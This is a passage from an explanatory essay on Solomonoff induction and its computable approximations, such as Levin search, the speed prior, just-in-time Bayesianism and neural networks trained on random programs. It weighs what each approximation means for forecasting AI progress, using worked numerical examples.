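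The resulting sequence can be very simple. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, notes that a forecaster who treats every bit as a fair coin toss fails in this way on an endless string of zeros. Against Laplace's rule of succession, the recipe produces 0, 1, 0, 1, repeating forever. The rule gives the first four bits probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5, and it never gives any bit in the sequence a probability above 1/2. The toy machine described earlier had a four-bit program for the same pattern.

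Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, apply the construction to the universal prior M. If M were computable, some program of L bits would print a sequence in which M gives each bit a probability of at most one half, given the bits before it. M would then give the first t bits a probability of at most 2^−t. But dominance guarantees those bits a probability of at least 2^−L for every t. These bounds contradict each other once t is larger than L, so M is not computable.

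The argument shows that a bounded prior can miss a pattern whose program is slow to run, even if that program is short. The program for the defeating sequence is only the forecaster's program plus a short recipe, but it has to carry out all the forecaster's calculations before it prints each bit. Nobody has reason to think that AI progress follows the one sequence designed to defeat a particular forecaster.

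### Silent programs and the halting problem

Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. This is the halting problem, and it affects M because M is the total weight of the programs that eventually print the record. Solomonoff's *Algorithmic Probability* (2009) describes a loop that takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, otherwise triples it and adds one, and repeats until the result is 4 or less. The loop had ended for every starting number up to more than sixty million, but when Solomonoff wrote, nobody had proved that it always would. If a program runs a loop like this before printing its next bit, an observer may be unable to tell whether the program is slow or will never print the bit.

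A computer can still approach M from below. It runs the first program for one step, then the first two programs for two steps each, and so on, so every program eventually gets as much time as it needs. Whenever a program finishes printing the record, the computer adds that program's weight to a running total, which never falls and approaches M(x).

The forecaster also needs an upper limit to know how far the total still has to rise. If every program printed a full record, the probabilities of all records of the same length would add up to one. The forecaster could then get an upper limit for this record by subtracting the running totals of all the others from one, and could stop once that limit was close to this record's own running total. But some programs never print a full record, and nobody can calculate how much of the weight they hold.

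### Approximating the forecasts

Approximations to M can only rise as the calculation runs. A forecast is the ratio M(past, next) / M(past), and since both parts rise, the ratio can rise or fall. Suppose the toy machine also has two very slow three-bit programs, and the record is again 010. The table shows the forecast after each program finishes printing the record and its next bit.

| Program that has just finished | Weight found for 010 | Weight found for 0101 | Forecast of a 1 |
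|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 for ever | 4/64 | 4/64 | 100% |
| Print 01, then 0 for ever | 5/64 | 4/64 | 80% |
| Slow program that prints 0100… | 13/64 | 4/64 | 31% |
| Slow program that prints 0101… | 21/64 | 12/64 | 57% |

Someone who stopped at 80 per cent would have no way of knowing that the next change would take the forecast to 31.

A quantity is limit-computable if a program can produce a series of estimates that settles on the right value, even if nobody can tell when the estimates are close. Leike and Hutter prove that M's forecasts are limit-computable and that no procedure can approach all of them from below. Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof of the second result, which resembles Putnam's. If such a procedure existed, it could be used to build a sequence by writing 1s until its rising estimate of the probability of another 1 passes 50 per cent, then writing a 0 and starting again.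 The estimate must eventually pass 50 per cent, because M's probability for another 1 approaches 100 per cent as a run of 1s continues. The resulting sequence is computable, but M's forecasts never converge on it, which contradicts the proven result that they converge on every computable sequence.

The usual correction for programs that stop producing output leaves the forecasts limit-computable, but not computable in any stronger sense. Leike and Hutter also examine a version of the prior that excludes all such programs, and show that it is not even limit-computable for some universal machines.

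In practice, a forecaster has to stop the calculation at some point. Sterkenburg observes that if a computable rule determines when to stop, the rule and the approximation together make a computable forecaster, so Putnam's argument applies and the forecaster no longer has a guarantee that covers every computable pattern. If no computable rule determines when to stop, nobody can carry out the method. He adds that anyone willing to accept an incomputable method could choose a simpler one, a mixture of all computable probability distributions, which has no silent programs to correct for.

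### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of universal induction answer the objection about description languages by saying that different universal priors converge as data accumulate. When critics object that nobody can compute the prior, defenders reply that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that defenders cannot rely on both replies.

A computable approximation gives probability zero to the infinite sequence that Putnam's recipe builds against it. Another approximation, based on a different machine or a different way of cutting the calculation short, may give that sequence a positive probability. The theorem behind the first reply requires both priors to give probability zero to the same events, so it does not apply to such a pair. Neth, citing work by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, reports that a prior must then give some probability to the two ending up in maximal disagreement after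 being updated on the same evidence. In an extreme example, one forecaster assumes fair coin tosses and another is certain of zeros. After a million zeros, they still give the next zero probabilities of 50 and 100 per cent.

Neth argues that if we accept only approximations that agree about what is impossible, all of them will exclude some computable patterns in advance, which is the kind of assumption the universal prior was meant to avoid. He also considers someone who holds the exact prior as their real belief and uses approximations only to report it. That would escape the dilemma, but he doubts that any physical agent can have a prior it cannot compute.

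Neth is right that the two replies conflict. This matters little to an AI forecaster, however, because long-run convergence helps little with only a few dozen observations. Also, two approximations can disagree permanently only if at least one omits the process that generates the data, since any approximation that includes it converges to its probabilities.

### Solomonoff's defence

Solomonoff accepted the mathematics and gave a diagonal argument of his own, but he maintained that incomputability "in no way inhibits" practical prediction. A forecaster with limited time looks for the set of models with the largest total weight, and can compare two sets by their totals without knowing how far either is from the exact sum. The forecaster also needs an estimate of future errors, which cross-validation can supply by fitting models to part of the data and testing them on the rest. Solomonoff even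 counted incomputability as a merit, because every computable method has patterns it can never learn, whereas a search that continues indefinitely will eventually reach any of them.

This is a good defence when there are plenty of comparable data, but an AI milestone that happens only once gives a forecaster no earlier success to test on. A larger total weight also does not always bring a better forecast, as the change from 80 to 31 per cent and back to 57 illustrates. In a 1997 abstract, Solomonoff called the practical approximations "resource bounded probability" and wrote that some of their properties are quite different from those of the exact prior.

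### Counting programs

The number of programs a computer can test limits how good an approximation can be. There are 2^L strings of exactly L bits and about 2^(L+1) strings of up to L bits. The table assumes that every string is a program and that a computer tests a billion of them a second, running each for one step.

| Longest program | Number of programs | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 2.1 billion | 2 seconds |
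| 40 bits | 2.2 trillion | 37 minutes |
| 50 bits | 2.3 × 10^15 | 26 days |
| 60 bits | 2.3 × 10^18 | 73 years |
| 280 bits | 3.9 × 10^84 | 10^68 years |

At 7 bits a character, 280 bits is a 40-character line of code. A million such computers would extend the search by only 20 bits, and going from 60 bits to 280 in the same time would take 220 doublings of computing power. Even Neth's short Python program for printing endless zeros has 19 characters on one line, or 133 bits. The table also understates the time needed, because a program takes at least seventy steps to print seventy yearly bits. Allowing for that shortens the search's reach by about six bits.

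However, counting characters exaggerates the difficulty, because most strings of characters are not valid programs. A compact language designed for trend curves might express "add one every year until 2030, then add nothing" in 50 bits, as the earlier example assumed, and a search of that size is feasible. But the language's designer then determines which hypotheses the search can find.

### Running every small machine

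Researchers have exhaustively searched small Turing machines. A machine with n states and two symbols has 2n instructions, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each instruction has 4n + 2 possible forms, because the machine can either write one of the two symbols, move left or right and enter any of the n states, or write one of the two symbols and halt. That makes (4n + 2)^(2n) machines. For five states the number is 22^10, or 26,559,922,791,424, and *Algorithmic Complexity for Short Binary Strings Applied to Psychology* (2011) reports an experiment that covered all of them.

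The experiment started each machine on a blank tape and, if the machine halted, recorded the string on the tape. A string that many machines produce tends to have a short description, so the negative logarithm of its frequency estimates its Kolmogorov complexity. *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) credits the five-state exploration to Soler-Toscano, Zenil, Delahaye and Gauvrit. It extended the method to larger alphabets with a mid-sized supercomputer, and its data cover all strings of up to 11 items written in four symbols.

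A forecaster could use such frequencies to compare the two possible continuations of a very short record. But the searches are still small compared with what hypotheses about AI would require. Specifying one of the 26 trillion five-state machines takes about 45 bits. There are about 3,600 times as many six-state machines, and specifying one takes about 56 bits.

### How long to wait

An exhaustive search also needs a rule for when to stop running a machine that has not halted. The Busy Beaver number for n states is the largest number of steps that any halting n-state, two-symbol machine takes when started on a blank tape. Where this number is known, the search can discard any machine that runs for longer, because it will never halt. For one to four states the numbers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Nobody had proved the five-state value when the large searches took place, so *Calculating Kolmogorov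 Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) describes how to choose a cut-off on theoretical and experimental grounds.

In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge published a computer-checked proof that the five-state value is 47,176,870. In 2022 Pavel Kropitz had found a six-state machine that halts only after more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on). No computer could run such a machine to the end, though a proof can settle what it does.

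No computable formula gives an upper bound for all the Busy Beaver numbers. If one did, a computer could solve the halting problem for these machines by running each one for that many steps. Before it reaches 60 bits, an exhaustive search will therefore include machines that it cannot handle just by running them until they halt.

### Levin search

In 1973 Leonid Levin published a search method that works in phases so that slow programs don't block the others. Phase k runs every program of up to k bits, giving a program of L bits 2^(k−L) steps. In phase 40, for example, a 10-bit program gets about a billion steps and a 30-bit program about a thousand. A phase takes at most 2^k steps, and this limit doubles with each phase. A program of L bits that needs t steps finishes at about phase L + log₂ t, so finding it takes about 2^L × t steps. At a billion steps a second, finding a 40-bit program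 that needs a million steps would take about 35 years.

Levin designed the method for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding a program that reproduces a given record. It finds one solution and does not compute the total weight of all solutions, but a forecaster can let it run until time is up and average the predictions of every program it has found. These will be the programs for which L + log₂ t is below some limit, so each doubling of a program's running time counts against it as much as an extra bit of length.

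Ray Solomonoff made Levin search central to his plans for machine learning, though he conceded in 2002 that the simple version is practical only for very small problems. He measured the difficulty of finding a solution by its "conceptual jump size", which is the running time divided by the prior probability, or again 2^L × t (discussed in Grace Solomonoff's *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*). To keep the jumps small, he wanted to train the system on a sequence of increasingly hard problems and update the probabilities that guide the search after each one. This amounts to changing the description language with experience. For AI forecasting, someone would have to choose the training problems, perhaps from the histories of earlier technologies, and that choice would influence which hypotheses the system found.

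### The speed prior

In 2002 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber used the same idea to define a prior, which he called the speed prior. To draw a hypothesis from it, toss a coin until it lands heads. If that takes i tosses, the machine may run for 2^i steps. The machine then reads random bits as its program, and each bit it reads halves the allowance. A program of L bits that needs t steps therefore needs an initial allowance of about 2^L × t, which has a probability of about 2^−L / t. The random bits spell out that program with probability 2^−L, so its weight is roughly

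2^(−2L) / t

Each extra bit of length divides a hypothesis's weight by four, and each doubling of its running time halves the weight. Suppose one hypothesis takes a thousand steps to calculate a growth curve, and another of the same length takes a trillion steps to simulate the decisions of AI companies. The simulation starts with a billionth of the curve's weight.

The speed prior is computable, and its approximations have a known bound on their error. The step allowance exceeds 2^i with probability 2^−i, so a forecaster who has worked through all allowances up to 2^i has missed at most that much weight. But making the bound small enough can take a lot of computation. If the best program for a record has 30 bits and takes a thousand steps, its weight is about 2^−70. To be sure that the missed weight is no larger than this, the forecaster has to continue to allowances of about 2^70 steps,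 which could take about 37,000 years at a billion steps a second.

Since the speed prior is computable, Putnam's argument implies that it fails on some computable sequences, namely those that take a long time to compute. Its regret relative to a program of L bits is at most about 2L + log₂ t, where t is the number of steps the program needs to print the record so far. If a program prints seventy entries in a thousand steps, the log₂ t term is about ten bits. But if its running time doubles with every entry, the term reaches seventy bits after seventy entries. Someone who answered 50 per cent every time would also lose seventy bits, so the bound guarantees nothing useful for such a program.

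The penalty on computation time suits AI forecasting better the more closely fast hypotheses can match the predictions of slow ones. Simulating an economy person by person would take an enormous number of steps, but a hypothesis only has to predict the measurements, and a simple curve may do that almost as well. The penalty does more harm if the outcome depends on details that the curve leaves out, such as how competing companies respond to one another.

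### Limits that can be proved

Zimmermann and Cremers, in *Making Solomonoff Induction Effective*, set time limits by mathematical proof instead. Their system searches for functions that it can prove, from chosen axioms, always give an answer, and it uses these functions to set how long programs may run. It suspends a program that exceeds the limit and reactivates it once the limit has risen far enough. Each suspension or reactivation lowers the program's weight, as extra bits would. The system can learn any sequence that some program generates within a time limit of this kind, so stronger axioms allow it to learn more.

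Zimmermann and Cremers also point out that time keeps passing in a real environment while a forecaster calculates, so they add clock ticks to the record for moments when nothing new has arrived. With the ticks included, every computable sequence has a program that prints it at a steady pace, and their system can learn all such sequences. They conclude that effective universal induction is possible.

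This result is consistent with Putnam's theorem, because a process that computed each forecast and then did the opposite would fall behind the clock. By the same reasoning, the forecaster must fall behind too. If it could issue a forecast at every tick, Putnam's method would produce a steadily paced sequence that it failed to learn. The result also sets no limit on how many observations the forecaster needs, so it does not guarantee that a forecast based on seventy yearly observations is reliable.

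## What is lost when the list of hypotheses is cut short

Any version of the universal prior that a forecaster can run leaves out some programs, usually those above a chosen length. Each excluded program had very little weight, but leaving it out can damage the forecast far out of proportion to that weight.

### What a length limit does

In the ordinary programming language of the earlier example, "add one every year" took 30 bits and "add one every year until 2030, then add nothing" took 50. If a forecaster admits only programs of up to 40 bits, the second rule has a prior of zero, and its probability stays at zero however many years pass without an increase.

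If every program on the list prints definite numbers, the forecaster will notice when none of them fits the data. The first flat year rules out the rule that growth never ends, and if nothing else on the list fits, the total weight is zero and the formula for the next forecast divides zero by zero. The failure is harder to see when the hypotheses allow for noise. A few flat years may not rule out a noisy growth curve, so the forecaster keeps weighing it against other growth curves when all of them are wrong.

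The exact prior gives the 2030 rule a weight of 2^−50, less than a millionth of a billionth. By dominance, that weight limits the mixture's regret relative to the rule to 50 bits on data of any length. If the shortened list leaves out the rule, its weight is zero and this limit no longer applies. The regret then stays small only if some program still on the list makes nearly the same forecasts as the rule.

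In return for cutting the list short, the forecaster gets a finite calculation that others can repeat with the same result, provided running time is limited too. Every hypothesis assigns a probability to the same record, so the forecaster can measure in bits how much better one does than another. Others can also read the list and see what is missing from it. For example, a critic of the earlier comparison of four trend curves can see that it has no curve with two changes of pace, add one and run the comparison again.

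### How a forecaster becomes confident and wrong

A prior is misspecified when every hypothesis it gives weight to is false. If the process generating the data is steady, a Bayesian forecaster with such a prior converges on the listed hypothesis closest to the truth, the one with the lowest average log loss on data from that process.

Suppose that each month there is a 75 per cent chance that a new AI system sets a record on some benchmark, regardless of what happened in earlier months. A forecaster considers only two hypotheses, that the monthly chance is 50 per cent or that it is 95 per cent, and considers them equally likely at first.

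| Monthly chance of a record | On the forecaster's list | Average log loss per month |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (the truth) | No | 0.81 bits |
| 50% | Yes | 1.00 bits |
| 95% | Yes | 1.14 bits |

The 95 per cent hypothesis is closer to the true figure of 75 per cent than the 50 per cent hypothesis is, but it loses 4.3 bits in every month without a record. After 100 months, 75 of them with records, the odds are about 12,400 to 1 in favour of 50 per cent. The forecaster is then more than 99.99 per cent sure of a wrong hypothesis. As a result, the forecaster gives six record months in a row a probability of 1.6 per cent, when the true probability is 18 per cent. Another 100 months like these would raise the odds to about 150 million to 1.

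*Just-in-time Bayesianism* (Sempere, 2023) describes someone who believes that a coin lands tails either two-thirds or one-third of the time. Sempere notes that if the tosses are half heads and half tails, the two hypotheses end up equally probable, though neither is right. But a fair coin rarely gives exactly equal numbers. Each tail doubles the odds on the first hypothesis and each head halves them, so after 100 fair tosses there is about an even chance that the odds are at least 256 to 1 one way or the other. After 10,000 tosses the chance is 94 per cent. As the tosses continue, the person can go from being nearly certain of one wrong hypothesis to being nearly certain of the other.

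Posterior probabilities can't reveal any of this, because they only compare the listed hypotheses with one another. One also has to check how well the best of them predicted the data. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, imagine a food inspector who tests five dishes for salmonella. She assumes that 1 per cent of dishes are infected in a clean kitchen and 20 per cent in a dirty one. All five tests are positive. If she began with even odds, she is now more than 99.9999 per cent sure that the kitchen is dirty. Yet even in a dirty kitchen, the chance of five positives is only 1 in 3,125, so she considers a third hypothesis, that her test strips are contaminated.

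### Whether anyone has the right hypothesis about AI

In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, suspects that the true hypothesis about AI is probably missing from the set that forecasters start with. Sempere accepts Bayesian reasoning as a good model of a perfect reasoner, but that reasoner has unlimited memory and computing power, and a set of hypotheses that includes the true one. People can approximate this well enough for coin flips and blackjack. Weather forecasts have improved because people cared enough to devote supercomputers and trained researchers to them.

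As evidence that AI is harder, he cites the rise of large language models, which he says observers in general failed to predict. He says the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, also failed to predict it and did not direct its efforts towards making such systems safer. He connects this with the scientific revolutions described by the historian Thomas Kuhn, in which a field replaces its basic framework. For a reasoner with limited memory, a revolution happens when somebody finds a true hypothesis outside the old list and everyone has to recalculate.

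The example is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who had thought of large language models in 2015 and given them a 2 per cent chance of dominating the field would have been nearly as surprised as someone who had never thought of them. Surprise alone therefore doesn't show whether a person had missed the hypothesis or had only given it a low probability. The difference matters a great deal afterwards, because Bayes' rule would have raised the 2 per cent as results came in but could not have raised the probability of a hypothesis that wasn't on the list.

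How much a missing hypothesis matters also depends on the question. Someone could extrapolate benchmark scores without knowing what kind of system would achieve them, but had to know that to choose which safety research to fund.

### Searching only when the forecasts fail

Sempere's remedy takes its name from just-in-time compilation, in which a computer translates a program into machine instructions while running it instead of beforehand. A just-in-time Bayesian starts with a few hypotheses and updates them in the usual way. If they don't predict the world well enough, the forecaster searches for more hypotheses and redoes the past updates with those included.

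Sempere expects this to work best when the chance of an event rises gradually before it happens, as with an approaching war, because the forecaster then has time to search for new hypotheses. An abrupt jump in AI capability would leave less time. Sempere also admits that Bayes' rule does not set the prior of a hypothesis added late, and that he has not explained how the forecaster would find it.

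It is also hard to tell when the old hypotheses have failed. In the benchmark example, a forecaster who believes the monthly chance of a record is 50 per cent expects to lose exactly one bit a month and does, so they can't detect the failure from the log loss. They can detect it by counting the records, because the probability of 75 or more in 100 months would be about 3 in 10 million if the hypothesis were true. A forecaster therefore has to decide which checks to run as well as which hypotheses to list.

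A universal prior determines how much weight to give a hypothesis added late, because each program's length fixes its weight in advance. If the forecaster raises the length limit from 40 bits to 50 and redoes the calculation on the whole record, the forecast is the same as if the limit had been 50 bits from the start. But the forecaster must search all the new programs, which takes about a thousand times as long as the search up to 40 bits.

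### Sempere's algorithm

Sempere, in *A computable version of Solomonoff induction*, turns the idea into a procedure that goes through programs in order, starting with the simplest:

1. Begin with a small set of programs from the front of the order.
2. If none of them reproduces the record so far, try the next program, and the one after that, until one does.
3. Forecast with the programs that fit. When the next bit arrives, discard every program that predicted it wrongly. If none is left, return to step 2.

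Sempere proves that this finds the right program in finite time. Suppose the simplest program that prints the whole sequence is number j in the order. Each of the finitely many earlier programs eventually prints something that doesn't match the data and is eliminated, so the procedure reaches number j and stays there.

On the four-program machine from earlier, the procedure starts with only "print 0 for ever". It forecasts a 0 with certainty, which is right, and then another 0, which is wrong. It skips "print 1 for ever", which doesn't match the first bit, and moves to "repeat 01 for ever". After 010, it puts the probability that the next bit is 1 at 100 per cent, whereas the mixture put it at 80 per cent. If the next bit is 0, the procedure's log loss is infinite.

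Sempere calls such early probabilities "very janky". He points out that the procedure gives the correct next bit a probability of zero just before the last wrong program fails. He suggests keeping as many programs that fit the record as time and memory allow, and accepts that this slows the search for the right one. His formula also counts all surviving programs equally. Giving shorter ones more weight would bring the forecasts closer to those of a universal prior.

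Nothing in the procedure shows when it has reached number j, because a program that has matched seventy years of zeros may still be wrong about the next year. The proof also gives no useful limit on how long reaching j will take, since more than a quadrillion programs could come before a 50-bit program.

The data must also be exact, because one wrongly recorded bit permanently eliminates the true program. METR corrected its time horizons in March 2026, and the earlier values could have eliminated any program that printed the correct ones. If the measurements contain random noise, no short program will keep printing them exactly, and the procedure moves on to longer and longer programs that store the past data. It could instead use hypotheses that give probabilities, as the mixture does, but then a single observation would rarely eliminate any of them and the proof would no longer apply.

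The proof also assumes that a computer can run every program until it prints its next bit, but some never print one. Sempere therefore adds a version with a time limit. It runs each program for a set number of seconds, puts aside the ones that have printed nothing, and gives them another second in the next round. This keeps the procedure from getting stuck, but the guarantee no longer holds for every computable sequence. A fast wrong program can fit the past and make its forecast before the slow correct one has finished. As long as the procedure always produces a forecast, Putnam's recipe yields a computable sequence on which the procedure never converges.

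Philosophers and computer scientists have studied the general method as "learning by enumeration". Belot shows in *Mechanical Turkeys* that it always works if one ignores the limits of computation. But no computer can list all the programs that always give an answer without also including some that don't. As a result, there are many families of sequences that some computable forecaster can learn, but that none can learn by enumeration. A Bayesian forecaster with a computable prior can learn any family that some computable forecaster can, but Belot finds that in general it can't also become highly confident in its forecasts, even with unlimited data.

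### A test bed of integer sequences

Sempere implements these ideas in code in *Models of Bayesian-like updating under constrained compute*. The models' world is the *Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences*, a database with more than 359,000 entries in January 2023. Given the first few numbers of a sequence, each model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations.

The unconstrained model counts how often each continuation occurs in the whole encyclopedia. Another model does the same with 10 per cent of the entries, then 20 per cent, and so on up to all of them. The just-in-time model starts with a small share of the entries and adds more whenever it fails to predict, meaning that its earlier predictions did not include the correct continuation. In a planning note, Sempere (2023) equates a new hypothesis with a new entry that contains the numbers seen so far.

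The record 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 fits at least two hypotheses. If the terms are powers of two, the next is 32. If they are the largest numbers of regions that a circle can be divided into by drawing straight lines between 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points on it, the next is 31. A model with only the first hypothesis on its list would be certain of 32, and would need to add more hypotheses after seeing 31.

Sempere's description of the project doesn't compare the models' accuracy, so it shows that one can program just-in-time Bayesianism but not that the method forecasts well. The test bed also leaves out what makes AI hard to forecast, because the correct sequence is always in the encyclopedia and a model that searches far enough will find it.

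One unfinished part of the project approaches that problem through infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which hypotheses may describe only part of the world and the forecaster guards against the worst case. Suppose the record alternates between two sequences from the encyclopedia. Sempere estimates that storing every possible pair would turn 70 megabytes of data into more than a terabyte. A forecaster with separate hypotheses for the odd and even positions needs only the original 70 megabytes. A forecaster could treat a record that alternates between AI spending and benchmark scores the same way, but separate hypotheses would miss any effect of spending on scores.

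### Reserving probability for the unknown

A forecaster can set aside some probability for "none of the above" at the start, rather than wait for a failure. The philosopher Abner Shimony discussed such a catch-all hypothesis in 1970 and suggested giving it no numerical prior. Choosing a number for the prior is easy enough, but choosing a likelihood is harder because "none of the above" doesn't imply any particular probability for the data.

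Suppose the food inspector reserves 10 per cent for the catch-all and divides the rest evenly between a clean and a dirty kitchen. If she gives the five positive tests the same probability under the catch-all as they had on average under her two named hypotheses, the catch-all stays at 10 per cent. If she assumes that each test is a fair coin toss under the catch-all, its probability rises to 96 per cent. The phrase "none of the above" gives her no reason to prefer either assumption. It also gives her no forecast for the sixth dish, just as putting 10 per cent on "something about AI that nobody has thought of" gives no probability for a milestone by 2030.

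Wenmackers and Romeijn respond by leaving the prior and likelihood of the catch-all as symbols without values. The absolute probabilities then contain unknowns, but the ratios between named hypotheses do not. In the version they prefer, the forecaster normally states every probability assuming that one of the named hypotheses is true. When somebody proposes a new hypothesis, the forecaster takes its prior out of the catch-all's prior and recalculates. They accept that this gives only conditional beliefs.

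In *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) doubt that a purely symbolic probability means anything. If the reserve has no definite size, we cannot tell whether a new hypothesis has taken too much of it. They find it more natural to make all probabilities conditional on the list, as statisticians usually do. On that reading, the 70 per cent given to an S-curve in the earlier comparison assumed that one of the four curves was right.

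For a bounded universal prior, the programs above the limit form a catch-all hypothesis with definite content. Each program has a weight and assigns a probability to the record, but nobody can compute the total.

### Evidence that came before the hypothesis

Evidence that forecasters are already certain of can seem to support a hypothesis they add later, but updating on it again would change nothing. The philosopher Clark Glymour identified this problem in 1980. LessWrong's *problem of old evidence* illustrates it with general relativity, which explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers already knew about, and did so better than any earlier theory. According to Bayesian Spectacles' *The Problem of Old Evidence*, the philosophers Jan Sprenger and Stephan Hartmann count this among the most troubling challenges to the Bayesian account of evidence. An AI forecaster faces it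 whenever someone devises a theory to explain the faster growth of time horizons already observed since 2024.

Wenmackers and Romeijn propose going back to assign the new hypothesis the prior it would have had, then applying the old data to it. If the inspector gives all three of her hypotheses equal priors, she finds that contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a dirty kitchen, without having to order another dish.

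But people tend to design late hypotheses to fit the data. Sterkenburg and de Heide consider a process that produces a 1 nine times in ten. After only ten observations, a new hypothesis that matches all of them perfectly can start with a prior of 1 in 200 and still end up with more than a tenth of the probability. If such hypotheses keep being added, and each gains that much probability before it fails, the forecaster may never converge on the true probabilities, even if the true hypothesis is already on the list. Convergence is safe if only finitely many hypotheses are added. With AI trend curves, people can keep adding new ones for a long time. When the horizons measured in 2026 passed the S-curve's ceiling, a refitted S-curve with a higher ceiling replaced it.

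Sterkenburg and de Heide's solution is to treat a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the old data exactly as well as the forecaster did, so that it gains no advantage from fitting data already seen. They also limit how much prior it can take from the reserve. They prove that a forecaster who follows both rules converges. Under these rules, the inspector would have to order more dishes, and each further positive test would multiply the odds of contaminated strips against a dirty kitchen by five.

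Ignoring the old data does little harm in a restaurant, but a forecaster with only eight measurements of AI progress can hardly do without them. Minimum description length is a better compromise here, because it penalizes a late hypothesis for its extra length while still counting the old data. However, the forecaster has to fix the description language before seeing the surprise, or a curve tailored to the surprise can be given a short description.

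### Scenarios or probabilities

Sempere thinks it would be a mistake to respond to an incomplete list by giving up on probabilities and writing scenarios, which are detailed stories of how the future might go. He suggests that scenario planning could be even worse, because it may assume more strongly that we know the shape of events to come, or provide no way of noticing that none of the hypotheses is worth much. He compares this to social scientists learning that Bayesian calculations won't lead them to the right conclusion if they gave it too little prior probability. That would be no reason to go back to older statistical tests, which don't solve the problem either.

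Sempere doesn't compare the track records of the two methods, but his point about noticing failure is good. The inspector became suspicious because she had committed to a 20 per cent infection rate. A "dirty kitchen" scenario with no numbers would have seemed to fit five positive tests very well. Scenarios can still supply hypotheses if someone then works out what probability each gives to events whose outcomes will soon be known.

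One of the strategies Sempere proposes for AI follows the same reasoning. The forecaster formulates hypotheses rigorously, tracks the evidence for each, and adds new ones as they appear. The forecaster also turns commentators' views of the future into explicit probabilities and listens less to people whose predictions fail. Sempere hopes this would reveal some developments six months to two years sooner and that the gain would be worth the effort, though he doesn't claim to have measured it.

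## Computable substitutes: trained predictors and hypotheses written by language models

Instead of listing hypotheses by hand, a forecaster can train a neural network on the output of random programs or ask a language model to write the hypotheses. Both methods run on ordinary computers, but neither keeps the guarantee that the exact prior provides for every computable pattern.

### Learning a mixture from samples

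A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training gradually changes them to lower the network's loss, which here is its log loss on the next item of a sequence.

The four-program machine from earlier shows why such training produces a Bayesian mixture. Suppose someone feeds the machine coin flips 64 million times and keeps the runs in which the flips spell out a program. About 8 million runs print only zeros, 8 million print only ones, 4 million alternate, and 1 million print 01 and then zeros. The network is trained on these outputs without the programs. Of the 5 million sequences that begin with 010, 4 million continue with a 1. If the network gives that 1 a probability of 50 per cent, it loses one bit per sequence. At 99 per cent it loses 1.34 bits on average, because the loss is large on each of the million sequences that continue with a 0. The average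 loss is lowest, at 0.72 bits, when the probability is 80 per cent, which was also the mixture's forecast.

The same reasoning applies after any other opening. A network with the lowest possible average log loss therefore makes the same forecasts as the mixture, which weights each program by how often the sampling produces it. Training takes a lot of computation but happens only once. Afterwards the network forecasts without running any programs, whereas Levin search has to start again for each new record.

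*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) reports the first attempt to train networks on data from a universal machine. The Google DeepMind team used a language with seven instructions and stopped each program after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols of output, so the networks were learning a bounded prior. The team proved that the samples converge on that prior as their number grows, and on the exact prior if the bounds also grow.

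Most random programs print nothing of interest, so the team adjusted the sampling to favour promising ones, which raised the yield 137-fold. They proved that such adjustments keep the prior universal, because they amount to switching to another universal machine. Switching machines also changes which hypotheses start out probable.

### What the networks learned

The clearest test used sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend on a varying number of earlier symbols. An existing algorithm calculates the exact Bayesian mixture for these sequences. The largest Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, matched this algorithm. The largest LSTM, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory, came close.

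No such answer is available for the random programs, because nobody can compute the ideal forecasts. Grau-Moya and colleagues instead took the program that had generated each sequence, removed its redundant instructions, and used the shortened program's prior probability to set an upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss. All the networks had losses below this limit, and larger networks had lower losses than smaller ones. But the team calls the limit loose, and the ideal predictor's loss could also be far below it, so the comparison does not show how close the networks came to the ideal.

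Transformers trained only on random programs also did slightly better on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But Transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length of 256. Seventy yearly entries would fit easily within 256 symbols, but the background knowledge Hutter wants to put before them would not.

The number of samples is a tighter limit. Each network trained on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million in all. Random coin flips would produce a particular 26-bit program about once in that many draws. The rule that growth stops in 2030 took 50 bits in the earlier example, so the chance of drawing it at least once during training would be about 1 in 18 million. A network that had seen many similar programs might still forecast a plateau well. That ability to generalise is its main advantage over enumeration, but no theorem guarantees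 that it will generalise to a given pattern.

Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee universality and that random programs do not necessarily resemble the tasks people care about. They point out that the text used to train language models does resemble those tasks, because people wrote it.

### Whether language models already approximate the universal prior

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that ordinary language models already approximate Solomonoff induction. Their argument starts from compression. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and arithmetic coding can use these probabilities to store the actual word in about as many bits as the model's log loss on it. The model, the compressed text, a count of decoding steps and a random seed together form a program that prints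 the text and then continues it.

Wan and Mei add up 2^−length for these programs over all seeds. The total cannot exceed M, the universal prior's probability for the text, because these are only some of the programs that print it. Training lowers the log loss, which shortens the compressed text and raises the total towards M. Dividing the total for the text plus a next word by the total for the text alone gives, after normalisation, roughly the model's own probability for that word. They conclude that the model's predictions approximate Solomonoff induction.

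The weak point is how Wan and Mei count the model's parameters. A large model has billions of them, which would make the program enormously long, so they build the parameters into the universal machine and leave them out of the program's length. Rathmanner and Hutter's test for natural machines excludes this kind of machine, because its translator would have to contain the whole model. The last step would also work for any other forecaster. If a rule that always answers 50 per cent replaces the language model, the same division gives back 50 per cent. A total that stays below M and rises with training could also remain far below M.

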